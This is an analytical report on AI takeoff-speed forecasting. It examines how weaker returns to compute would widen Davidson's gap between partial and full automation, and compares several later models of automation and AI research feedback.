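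AI research is a small part of the economy, and Davidson expects AI to automate it sooner than most other work. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that when AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in the general economy, it will have automated 20% of AI research tasks on a conservative view and 40% on a somewhat aggressive one. By these guesses, if a laboratory reported that AI could do 40% of its research, AI might be able to do anywhere from 20% to 40% of tasks across the economy.

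A laboratory's figure for automation also depends on what it counts. Suppose routine tests used to make up 10% of its research work, and AI now runs ten times as many while people do everything else as before. AI then does just over half of the work by volume but has automated only 10% of the original tasks. Counting lines of code or completed experiments can therefore exaggerate automation. Counting a task as AI's work when a person still has to plan it and check the result exaggerates it further, because Davidson's definition of automation requires AI to replace the people doing the task.

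Training compute gives yet another estimate of how much today's systems can automate. With the interactive model's default settings, AI automation stays near zero until about 2029, when it reaches 1%. The early-2025 update estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP, a thousandth of the compute at which Davidson's best-guess curve rises above 0%. If those systems could automate 2.5% of research tasks, the curve starts at too high a level of compute.

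The update therefore held existing systems fixed at 2.5% automation and worked upwards, which gave a full-automation requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. When existing systems are the fixed point, a wider gap delays full automation. For a pessimistic scenario, the forecaster widened the gap between 1% and 100% automation from 6 to 8 orders of magnitude, which raised the full-automation requirement.

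The choice of starting point can matter more than the fall in returns. With a starting point of 10^27 effective FLOP, and ignoring the difference between 2020 and 2022 algorithms, full automation was 5.3 OOMs away on the update's figures. If returns fell to two thirds of their former level, it would be 8 OOMs away and require about 10^35 FLOP. From the same starting point, full automation was 9 OOMs away on Davidson's figures, and the same fall in returns would put it 13.5 OOMs away and require 10^40.5 FLOP. The gap between 20% and 100% AI grows from 4 OOMs to 6 in both cases, but the two requirements differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

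## From the width of the gap to years of takeoff

Davidson's simplest estimate of takeoff time leaves out automation. It counts only the progress people would make by spending more and improving chips and algorithms, as if developers used each new AI system just for demonstrations. Even in this case, a gap that is 50% wider takes more than 50% longer to cross.

### Crossing the gap with human investment alone

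Davidson estimates that once the expected surge in investment has begun, world spending on AI computation doubles about every three years. The computation a dollar buys initially doubles at about the same pace, and algorithms double in efficiency about every 2.2 years. Together these add roughly 0.4 OOMs of effective compute a year. Developers can also give the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips, which adds another 0.3 OOMs a year until the share reaches its limit. Effective compute therefore grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, and this rate later falls to 0.4.

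In his best-guess case the growing share of chips contributes one OOM in total. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the other three have to come at 0.4 a year, which takes 7.5 years, or about eight as he rounds it. A gap of 2 OOMs takes only two to three years. For a gap of G OOMs the same reasoning gives

years = (G − 1) ÷ 0.4.

The formula gives 12.5 years for a gap of 6 OOMs and 17.5 years for 8, both wider than the gaps Davidson worked out. Going from 4 OOMs to 6 makes the gap 50% wider but takes 67% longer to cross, because developers can raise the share of chips only once, and that gain covers a quarter of a 4-OOM gap but only a sixth of a 6-OOM gap.

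The formula assumes that growth in the share of chips contributes its full OOM before developers cross the gap. At 0.3 OOMs a year, that takes a little over three years. Developers cross about 2.3 OOMs in that time, so the formula works only for gaps at least that wide. For a narrower gap, the crossing time is the width divided by 0.7 OOMs a year, which gives 2.9 years for 2 OOMs.

The size of the gain also depends on when takeoff starts. In 2023 Davidson thought the largest run's share of the world's chips could still grow by 3 to 4 OOMs, but he expected only 1 to 2 OOMs of that growth to remain by 2030. If returns to compute fall evenly, 20% AI arrives later, and the share may have no room left to grow when takeoff begins. A gap of 6 OOMs would then take 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 years to cross, twice the original 7.5.

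### Present speeds and the limits on them

Measured growth has been much faster than 0.4 OOMs a year. In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson put the previous decade's growth at about one OOM a year, with 0.6 from compute and 0.4 from algorithms. He chose a lower figure for the future partly because he assumed the algorithms needed for full automation improve more slowly than those in the areas researchers have measured.

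More recent estimates are higher still. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year (0.70 OOMs) and that algorithmic progress is threefold a year (0.48 OOMs). At the combined rate of about 1.2 OOMs a year, developers would cross 4 OOMs in 3.4 years and 6 OOMs in 5.1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, though a forecaster who lowers returns to compute may have to revise such estimates too.

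Compute is unlikely to keep growing at this pace for the whole of a wide gap, partly because some of the growth comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A run of more than about nine months is probably a mistake, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Without the extra time, fivefold annual growth would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

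Larger amounts of compute also take longer to build. By Epoch AI's estimates, a company can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years, and at around $300 billion the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year between planning a project and using it. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. When Epoch accounts for longer lead times, the date moves to about 2035, so average growth over the period is half as fast.

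This forecast covers a company's whole stock of compute. Epoch thought training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two, because companies could devote more of their chips to training. It also acknowledged that lead times might lengthen much less than it expected, and xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Growth in compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 shows no sign of the slowdown so far.

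A wider gap tightens the limit on money more than any other limit. If algorithms supply half of the OOMs, a gap of 4 OOMs needs 100 times as much physical compute, and a gap of 6 needs 1,000 times as much. Starting from $15 billion of chips at constant prices, the smaller gap would cost $1.5 trillion and the larger $15 trillion, which is about 15% of a year's world output. Chips will get cheaper, but after five years of the 1.35-fold yearly improvement that Epoch measures, the larger gap would still cost over $3 trillion.

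Epoch expects investors to fund an expansion of compute in roughly tenfold steps and to check the returns at each step. Weaker returns would give them less reason to fund the next step, which could slow the growth of compute. This slowdown would lengthen takeoff beyond the effect of the wider gap alone.

In the last two rows of the table, growth continues at its present rate for the first two years of takeoff. Compute then grows by 0.31 OOMs a year, of which 0.18 comes from spending slowed by lead times and 0.13 from cheaper chips. In the last row, algorithmic progress also slows in the same proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed when they projected delays from slower compute growth. All the figures are rough calculations from the estimates above and assume no further speed-up from automation.

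| Growth of effective compute | Years for 4 OOMs | Years for 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 speeds | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Present growth throughout | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Present growth for two years, then slower compute | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| The same, with algorithms slowing too | 5.1 | 8.9 |

In the rows where growth slows partway, the wider gap takes 60% to 75% longer, because the fast early period covers less of it.

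### How automation speeds up progress

The Full Takeoff Model treats research and production as sets of interdependent tasks, so speeding up one task helps only to a limited extent while the others stay slow. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly across ten tasks. If AI takes over five tasks, the researchers can move to the other five, with twenty people on each. Output then doubles, provided AI does its tasks at least as quickly as the researchers now do theirs. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), which is 1.25 at 20% automation, 2 at 50% and 4 at 75%.

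AI can do better than keep pace, because developers can run far more copies than there were people. A standard formula from growth economics shows how much this helps:

output = [x × a^ρ + (1 − x) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here a is AI's output on each automated task and h is people's output on each remaining task, both relative to the level before automation. The parameter ρ describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When ρ is negative, the AI term shrinks toward zero as a grows, so the human term sets an upper limit. Since h is 1/(1 − x), that limit is 1/(1 − x) raised to the power 1 − 1/ρ. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the power 3. This gives the limits of 2 and 8 mentioned earlier for automating 20% and 50% of tasks, and a limit of 64 for 75%.

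The full model also includes work that neither people nor AI can do without equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would speed up chip research about 100-fold but raise world output only about sixfold. In software research, the equivalent constraint is compute for experiments.

The simulation moves forward in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and looks up the share of tasks AI can automate at that level. That share determines how fast chips, algorithms and the world economy improve. These improvements and new spending set the effective compute for the next step.

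At 6% automation, investment surges, which Davidson calls "wake up". The people and equipment devoted to chip research abruptly start growing by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the number of people in software research by 25% instead of 20%. This surge is already under way when takeoff begins at 20% automation. Human and AI contributions multiply, so if investment doubles the inputs to chip research and automation doubles them again, chip research has four times the input.

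In the simulation, crossing 4 OOMs takes about 12 years at Davidson's best-guess inputs without automation. The simple calculation gives eight years because it includes fewer bottlenecks. With automation, the simulated crossing takes about five years.

### What the simulations show

Davidson's 10,000 random runs give a very wide range of takeoff times. He later repeated them with a lower full-automation requirement, centred on 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The table shows both sets of results alongside his personal estimates. The results include only runs that reach full automation by 2100.

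| Percentile | Main simulations (years) | Lower requirement (years) | Davidson's own view (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

His own estimates are more spread out than the simulation results for two reasons. He thinks capability might jump suddenly, which would let AI cross even a wide gap in under a year. Otherwise, he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than the model implies, because the model leaves out the work of collecting data, putting AI to use in laboratories and moving staff to new tasks.

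The median takeoff in the main simulations is about two years shorter than in the best-guess run. Davidson attributes one of those years to the narrower median gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the other to letting AI automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy.

He also varied each input from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value while holding the others fixed. The full-automation requirement mattered most, followed by the gap, then how much a doubling of research effort speeds up research, and then the returns to software research. The requirement matters so much partly because AI that takes little compute to train arrives while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. Developers can then cross much of the gap by raising that share.

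Flatter scaling changes the two most important inputs, the full-automation requirement and the width of the gap. If it raises the requirement as well as widening the gap, both changes lengthen takeoff. But the 90th percentile of the main simulations is about 15 times the 10th, so the choice between a gap of 4 OOMs and one of 6 accounts for only a small part of the uncertainty.

### Whether automation cancels a wider gap

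A longer takeoff gives AI more time to help with its own development, so one might expect the extra help to make up for the extra distance. It doesn't if the speed-up depends only on the share of tasks that AI has automated. At 50% automation, AI would give research the same boost whether the gap was 4 OOMs wide or 6. Each stretch of the wider gap would be one and a half times as long, and developers would cross it at the same speed:

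years = (G ÷ v) × average of (1/m).

Here v is the speed without automation, m is the speed-up at each point, and the average is over the whole gap. The width appears only as G, so takeoff time is proportional to it. With the smallest speed-up in Davidson's formula, 1/m equals 1 − x, which falls from 0.8 at 20% automation to zero at 100%. If automation rises evenly with each OOM, the average of 1/m is 0.4. Automation then cuts takeoff time from 12 years to 4.8 for a gap of 4 OOMs, and from 18 years to 7.2 for a gap of 6.

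This calculation gives 4.8 years, very close to the simulation's five. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation assumes the smallest possible speed-up and leaves out several things that the simulation includes. Davidson noticed a similar match with a toy model of his own.

One omission is that research gets harder as it advances. In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative research spending improves the efficiency of algorithms by 1.25 doublings. If automation makes software research eight times as productive and keeps it there, cumulative research eventually reaches eight times the level it would otherwise have had, which makes algorithms about 13 times (8^1.25) as efficient. This one-time gain of 1.1 OOMs covers 28% of a 4-OOM gap but only 19% of a 6-OOM gap. With diminishing returns, widening the gap therefore lengthens takeoff more than proportionally.

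Investment has the opposite effect, because a longer takeoff gives it more time to build up. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research produces about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys, but the cumulative total's growth rate changes slowly. If growth in yearly spending rises from 5% to 17%, the total takes about eight years to reach 10% growth. Chips then improve by about 0.22 OOMs a year, twice the initial rate. A five-year takeoff ends before this happens, but a ten-year takeoff gets some of the benefit.

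The few published results suggest that these two effects roughly cancel. Takeoff took about five years in Davidson's best-guess run, which had a gap of 4 OOMs, and 8.6 years in the critic's test, which had a gap of 7 OOMs. The gap was 1.75 times as wide, and takeoff took about 1.7 times as long. In the random simulations, takeoff also shortened roughly in proportion to the gap, from about five years to four as the median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3. A straight line between the best-guess run and the critic's test gives about seven and a half years for a gap of 6 OOMs.

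That estimate depends on where in the gap the extra difficulty lies. The same 7 OOMs took 11 years on the critic's own curve, which puts most of the extra width below 50% automation. AI helps research much less at 30% automation than at 80%, so each additional OOM early in the gap takes longer than one near the end.

Davidson's slides give a takeoff of about half a year for a gap of 1 OOM, three years for 3.5 OOMs and 16 years for 8. These figures don't isolate the effect of the gap's width, because the slides also assume slower growth for wider gaps: 2 OOMs a year in the first case, 1.3 in the second and 0.5 in the third. At 1.3 OOMs a year throughout, crossing 8 OOMs would take about six years.

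### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Davidson had to guess how much partly automated research would speed up AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure it. They ask when AI progress would become a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that it keeps getting faster even with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three responses:

- how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort rises, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find
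- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If the product of the responses is greater than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates by itself, whereas if it is less than 1, the improvements get smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the product reaches 1 if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From AI engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore at about 0.6 of the level needed to sustain itself, though they see signs that it has been getting stronger. They call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope". Naam, in *Where's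 the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the 9% and 15% figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong.

Feedback below this threshold can still shorten takeoff a great deal. At a strength of 0.6, an improvement from outside leads to a second one 0.6 times as large, a third 0.36 times as large, and so on. The total effect eventually reaches 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the direct effect of the original improvement.

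Flatter scaling would reduce this multiplier. A better algorithm works like extra compute, so if each OOM of effective compute adds only two thirds as much capability, the third response also falls to two thirds of its size. Research would then have to become about 22% more productive per index point for progress to sustain itself. The strength of the feedback would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and the multiplier from 2.5 to 1.7. Widening the gap in a model like Davidson's already accounts for this loss, because automation then rises more slowly with each OOM, so subtracting the loss again would count it twice.

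The calculation applies to a fall in returns to compute from now on. If returns have been lower all along, past algorithmic progress must have been faster than the usual estimates, and research must be more productive than Cunningham and colleagues assume. That extra productivity would offset some or all of the loss.

The feedback may already be stronger than their estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Its best guess is that about 80% of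 the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some researchers at rival labs doubt the result's rigour or point out that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

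Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the pace of progress rose 1.9-fold. That difference is a good reason not to put self-reported productivity straight into a takeoff model. People may overestimate their gains, and experiments or decisions that AI hasn't sped up may hold back the rest of the work.

If METR is right, speeds measured in 2026 already include some automation feedback, and a forecaster who starts from them would count that feedback twice by applying Davidson's full 2.5-fold speed-up. In the simple calculation above, automating 20% of tasks has already made progress 1.25 times as fast when takeoff begins, so the rest of the gap adds only a factor of 2.

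AI-accelerated progress may also run into limits partway across the gap. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI improves one part of training but not another. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute that one of them needs, total efficiency only doubles, a gain of 0.3 OOMs. Further progress then depends on the process that AI cannot yet improve.

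They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Feedback needs only the narrow abilities, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI improved little at work with scarce training data. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, which are among the easiest to improve in this way. Davidson's gap ends only when AI can do every cognitive task, and developers may cross the last part much more slowly than a 1.9-fold speed-up on benchmarks suggests.

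## How later models state the same gap

Davidson's model takes the width of the gap as an input. Later models link compute to automation in other ways, and most have no parameter called the gap. To study weaker returns to compute with one of them, a forecaster has to find the equivalent parameter.

In all the later models, as in Davidson's, if returns to compute fall uniformly to a fraction r of their former level, every distance from today's systems grows by a factor of 1/r. The models differ in which parameter produces this increase, and some don't define a point of full automation, so the distance to it can't be measured in those models.

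### Tasks ranked by the compute they need

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank all human tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Φ(i) is the share of tasks that need compute of i or less. The automation index, I, is the highest level machines have reached, so machines can do a share Φ(I) of all tasks. The index grows at a constant exponential rate, as in Moore's law, and neither investment nor AI research speeds it up.

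Korinek and Suh's tasks are much smaller than the ones in job descriptions. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory and reading the expressions on students' faces. They argue that new jobs only recombine small tasks that people already did, so the full set of tasks never grows. If they are right, Davidson's difficulty with tasks that didn't exist in 2020 disappears, although nobody has compiled a list of these small tasks.

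In one version of the model, there is a most demanding task, I_max, because the human brain has finite computing capacity. The share of tasks automated is

Φ(I) = 1 − (1 − log I ÷ log I_max)^β.

With their choice of β = 1, this simplifies to log I ÷ log I_max, so each OOM automates the same share of tasks. If the easiest and hardest tasks are 5 OOMs apart, the gap between 20% and 100% automation is 4 OOMs. If returns fall to two thirds of their original level, the whole range grows to 7.5 OOMs and the gap to 6.

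Korinek and Suh choose the number of years until full automation, rather than a range in OOMs. They use 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another, based on a prediction by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Their simulations start with machines already doing 61% of tasks, a figure they picked to match labour's share of income, so the closest equivalent of Davidson's gap counts only the tasks that people still do. Going from automating a fifth of those tasks to automating all of them takes 16 of the 20 years in the slower scenario and 4 of the 5 in the faster one.

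The width of the gap then depends on how fast the index grows. Korinek and Suh mention two trends it might follow. Chip performance doubles about every two years, and the training compute of leading AI systems doubled about every six months. Over sixteen years, the index would grow by 2.4 OOMs at the slower pace and 9.6 at the faster one (calculated here). The gap in the same scenario could therefore be much narrower or much wider than Davidson's 4 OOMs.

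Since the index grows at a fixed rate, flatter scaling lengthens the crossing in exact proportion, and 16 years become 24.

Comparing this model with Davidson's requires one more conversion, because Korinek and Suh measure the compute needed to carry out a task, whereas Davidson measures the compute needed to train the AI. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger needs about ten times as much compute to run on the same text but 100 times as much to train. A range of 2 OOMs in the compute needed to carry out tasks would then correspond to 4 OOMs in training compute, but only if harder tasks need larger models. If they need the same model to work for longer, the compute needed to carry them out can rise without any change in training compute.

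Korinek and Suh's other version has no most demanding task. The share automated is

Φ(I) = 1 − I^(−λ),

where a smaller λ means that more of the work lies far out in the tail. Each OOM now removes the same fraction of the tasks that remain. Reducing the unautomated share tenfold always takes 1/λ OOMs, and no amount of compute reduces it to zero. Davidson's gap then has no finite value. One can still measure from 20% to some point short of 100%, such as 99%, which takes 1.9/λ OOMs.

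In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, the unautomated share shrinks by 1% a year, so going from 20% to 99% automation would take about 440 years. They designed this scenario to resemble the past century's economic growth, so it isn't a forecast of what AI will do.

Flatter scaling multiplies λ by r, which makes the tail thicker. This could change whether wages eventually collapse, as well as the timing. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages eventually collapse if the unautomated share shrinks faster than 18% a year, because automation then outpaces the accumulation of capital. If the share was shrinking at 24% a year and returns to compute fell to two thirds of their previous level, it would shrink at 16% instead, and wages would keep rising in the long run.

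They also combine the two versions, so that AI automates a large block of tasks within a few years but an endless tail of tasks stays with people, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. The distance from 20% to 80% automation could then be short, while the distance to 100% would be infinite. Tasks that the law reserves for people would not widen Davidson's gap, though, because he counts what AI could do if organisations chose to use it.

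### The gap as a fraction of the distance to full automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a simulation of how investment in AI and the world economy affect each other. Between the point where automation starts to rise and the point where it is complete, the share of tasks automated is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log10 C − log10 C_start) ÷ Δ.

Here C is effective compute, f₀ is the share of tasks already automated, and Δ is the distance in OOMs from C_start to full automation. Δ is the equivalent of Davidson's gap, and the paper credits him with the idea. Users don't enter it directly, however. They enter the full-automation requirement and a fraction:

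gap fraction = Δ ÷ (OOMs from today's largest run to full automation).

The defaults put the largest run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2025 and full automation at 10^36.5 FLOP, a distance of 10.8 OOMs. The gap is a fraction of that distance. The paper's parameter table gives a default fraction of 0.55, which makes the gap 5.9 OOMs, but the heading above its explanation gives 0.52, which makes it 5.6. The explanation supports 0.55. Epoch's researchers took studies of which tasks AI might take over as a sign that substantial automation was possible within a decade. On the trend at the time, a decade would add 5 OOMs of compute, leaving about 6 of the 10.8.

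They consider fractions from 0.4 to 0.8 plausible, which correspond to gaps of 4.3 to 8.6 OOMs. For the low end, they suppose that 2 OOMs could take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy. For the high end, they suppose that automation begins to rise after only 2 more OOMs.

Two differences in measurement make the default gap look wider than Davidson's. GATE's line starts at 10% automation, and the stretch from 20% to 100% is 5.3 OOMs. The base years also appear not to match. GATE counts effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2025, but its requirement for full automation comes from Cotra's report, which assumed the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year in between, full automation is about 2.4 OOMs closer than the defaults imply. Keeping the fraction at 0.55, the stretch from 20% to 100% shrinks to about 4.1 OOMs, almost exactly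 Davidson's estimate. (These adjustments are calculated here.)

Stating the gap as a fraction makes flatter scaling easy to represent. In the earlier example, 20% AI is 2 OOMs away and 100% AI is 6 OOMs away, so the gap is 4/6 of the distance to full automation. If returns fall to two thirds, the gap grows to 6 OOMs and the full distance to 9 OOMs, which leaves the fraction unchanged. A user of *GATE* therefore needs to raise only the full-automation requirement to widen the gap, while a user of Davidson's model has to change both the requirement and the gap.

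With GATE's defaults, the same fall in returns increases the distance to full automation from 10.8 to 16.2 OOMs, and the gap between partial and full automation from 5.9 to 8.9 OOMs. Full automation then requires 10^41.9 FLOP, which is above the paper's upper limit of 10^41. The requirement reaches that limit when returns fall to about 71% of their former level.

Suppose a forecaster raises GATE's full-automation requirement by 2 OOMs because only the hardest tasks turn out to need more compute. With the fraction fixed at 0.55, GATE also raises the compute needed to start automation by 0.9 OOMs, even though the easier tasks haven't changed. To keep the start where it was, the forecaster has to raise the fraction to 0.62.

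GATE's standard version also assumes that investors know the automation curve in advance, so if the gap is wide, they have planned for it from the start. An optional setting gives them several possible curves and lets them revise their beliefs as results come in. That setting better matches an unexpected fall in returns, since real investors would discover the wider gap only after paying for some of the training runs.

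### An S-shaped curve for AI research

Thomas Kwa built a smaller model for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. It has eight parameters and covers only AI research and development. The share of that work AI can automate is

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E_half ÷ E)^v),

where E is the effective compute of the best AI and E_half is the level at which AI can automate half the tasks. On a logarithmic scale this is an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The exponent v sets how steep it is, so v does the work of the gap.

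Kwa states his assumption as 1/v, which he calls automation slowness and puts between 1.5 and 4.2. A value of 2.5 means that effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between any two shares a and b:

OOMs from a to b = (1/v) × log10 [b(1 − a) ÷ (a(1 − b))].

From 20% to 99%, the logarithm is 2.6, so Kwa's range for 1/v corresponds to a gap of 3.9 to 10.9 OOMs. The researcher David Rein prefers a range of 2.1 to 4.2 for 1/v, which raises the lower end of the gap to 5.5 OOMs. Kwa describes his parameter values as "basically educated guesses", partly taken from other people's models.

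His curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so comparing it with Davidson's gap requires choosing an endpoint below 100%. The table shows how much this choice matters (all figures were calculated for this report).

| Endpoint, starting from 20% | OOMs if 1/v is 2.5 | OOMs if returns fall to two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 95% | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| 99% | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 99.9% | 9.0 | 13.5 |

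Kwa's curve at 1/v = 2.5 agrees with Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs if "full automation" means 90% automation. Moving the endpoint to 99% widens the gap by 67%, more than the fall in returns does.

Near the top, the curve behaves like Korinek and Suh's version in which there is no most demanding task, with v in place of λ. Each further 1/v OOMs reduces the unautomated share about tenfold. Kwa thinks this is reasonable because, once AI does more than half of the research, each equal gain in capability should let it take over the same fraction of the work people still do. The assumption is also deliberately conservative, since it rules out any level of capability at which people have nothing left to do.

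Flatter scaling divides 1/v by r. If returns fall to two thirds of their former level, a 1/v of 2.5 becomes 3.75. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032, and he found that slower automation pushes the date into 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. With the same fall in returns, any 1/v that starts above 2.4 ends up above 3.6. He thinks dates later than 2036 would also require research to become harder at the high end of his range.

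The last column of the table stretches the whole curve, but AI may already have crossed part of the gap. METR's note assumes that AI could automate between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. If the figure was 50%, AI had crossed 1.5 OOMs of the gap by then. Flatter scaling from that point on would stretch the remaining 5.0 OOMs to 7.5, making the whole gap 9.0 OOMs instead of 9.7.

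Kwa assumes that algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year at that time and that compute was growing 2.6-fold. Effective compute therefore grew 13-fold, or 1.1 OOMs, a year. At a constant pace, going from 50% to 99% would take 4.5 years at the old returns and 6.7 at the weaker ones. In his simulation the pace varies, because compute growth slows after 2029 while automation multiplies human researchers' productivity by 1/(1 − f), the same minimum speed-up as in Davidson's model.

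Since v is a guess, it would help to measure it. Kwa suggests repeating studies of how much AI speeds up research as models improve. If, for example, such studies showed automation rising from 20% to 37.5% in a year when effective compute grew 13-fold, 1/v would be about 2.9. After another year of the same compute growth, automation should reach 59% if returns hold and 52% if they fall to two thirds. On Kwa's formula, researchers would be 2.4 times as productive in the first case and 2.1 times in the second. Existing productivity studies are too imprecise to detect a difference that small, so it would probably take several years of studies to tell whether returns had fallen.

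### Milestones set by time horizon

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures automation by milestones instead of percentages of the economy. An Automated Coder can replace an AI company's entire coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher can replace its human researchers as well. The closest milestone to Davidson's 100% AI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher standard than his, and the forecasters warn that their extrapolation from AI research skills to general ones is very rough. The model is therefore most useful for studying the automation of coding.

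The forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons, decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and calculate how much effective compute it would take to get there. This gives them a requirement for full automation of coding without any comparison to the human brain. They then draw a curve for partial automation. As METR's note explains, it is S-shaped like Kwa's, but it heads for a ceiling of 105%, so it passes 100% at a finite level of compute. In Kwa's notation, the curve is

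f = 1.05 ÷ (1 + (E_mid ÷ E)^v), up to a maximum of 100%,

where E_mid is the midpoint of the curve. Going from 20% to 100% then takes 1.93 × (1/v) OOMs, or 4.8 if 1/v is 2.5. With a ceiling of 101% it would take 6.5 OOMs, and with 110% it would take 4.1 (calculated here). Kwa calls the choice of 105% "somewhat arbitrary". Nobody has evidence for one ceiling over another, yet the choice changes the gap by about as much as a fall in returns to two thirds.

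The forecasters fix the curve with two points, so users of the model don't set v. The first point is the requirement for an Automated Coder, where automation reaches 100%. The second is the forecasters' estimate of how much AI already helps with coding. A higher requirement therefore makes the curve flatter and widens the gap. That requirement depends mostly on the horizon an Automated Coder needs, how fast horizons are doubling now, and whether each doubling is easier or harder than the last.

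The required horizon is very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asks whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one. If each OOM of compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, going from one to the other would take nearly 7 OOMs of compute, more than Davidson's entire gap.

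A setting called the doubling difficulty growth factor, d, controls how the trend bends. If the next doubling of the horizon takes w OOMs of effective compute, the one after it takes w × d, and so on. The total for n doublings is

w × (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)).

The table applies this to ten doublings, which multiply the horizon about a thousandfold. It uses w = 0.66 OOMs, from the same estimate by Whitfill and colleagues. Its figures are illustrations, not outputs of the model.

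| Difficulty factor d | OOMs for ten doublings | OOMs if returns fall to two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (each doubling is easier) | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 1 (no change) | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 1.05 (each doubling is harder) | 8.3 | 12.5 |

An even fall in returns raises w by half and does not change d. At d = 0.9, this widens the distance about as much as raising d to 1 would. A forecaster who has lowered their estimate of returns and also stopped expecting doublings to get easier should therefore check that these are separate conclusions, not two interpretations of the same disappointing results.

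Kokotajlo prefers a value of d below 1 on theoretical grounds. If AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its time horizon has to become infinite at some finite level of compute, which can happen only if doublings get easier. With d = 0.9 and the other numbers above, the horizon becomes infinite after 6.6 OOMs. Kwa objects that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine d, and he reports that plausible values could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

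Kokotajlo's own test gives a smaller change. When he assumed that doublings of the horizon don't get easier and kept his other inputs, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034, five years later than before. When he also assumed that the horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to have done recently, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030. If returns fell to two thirds of their earlier level and effective compute kept growing at the same rate, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to six months.

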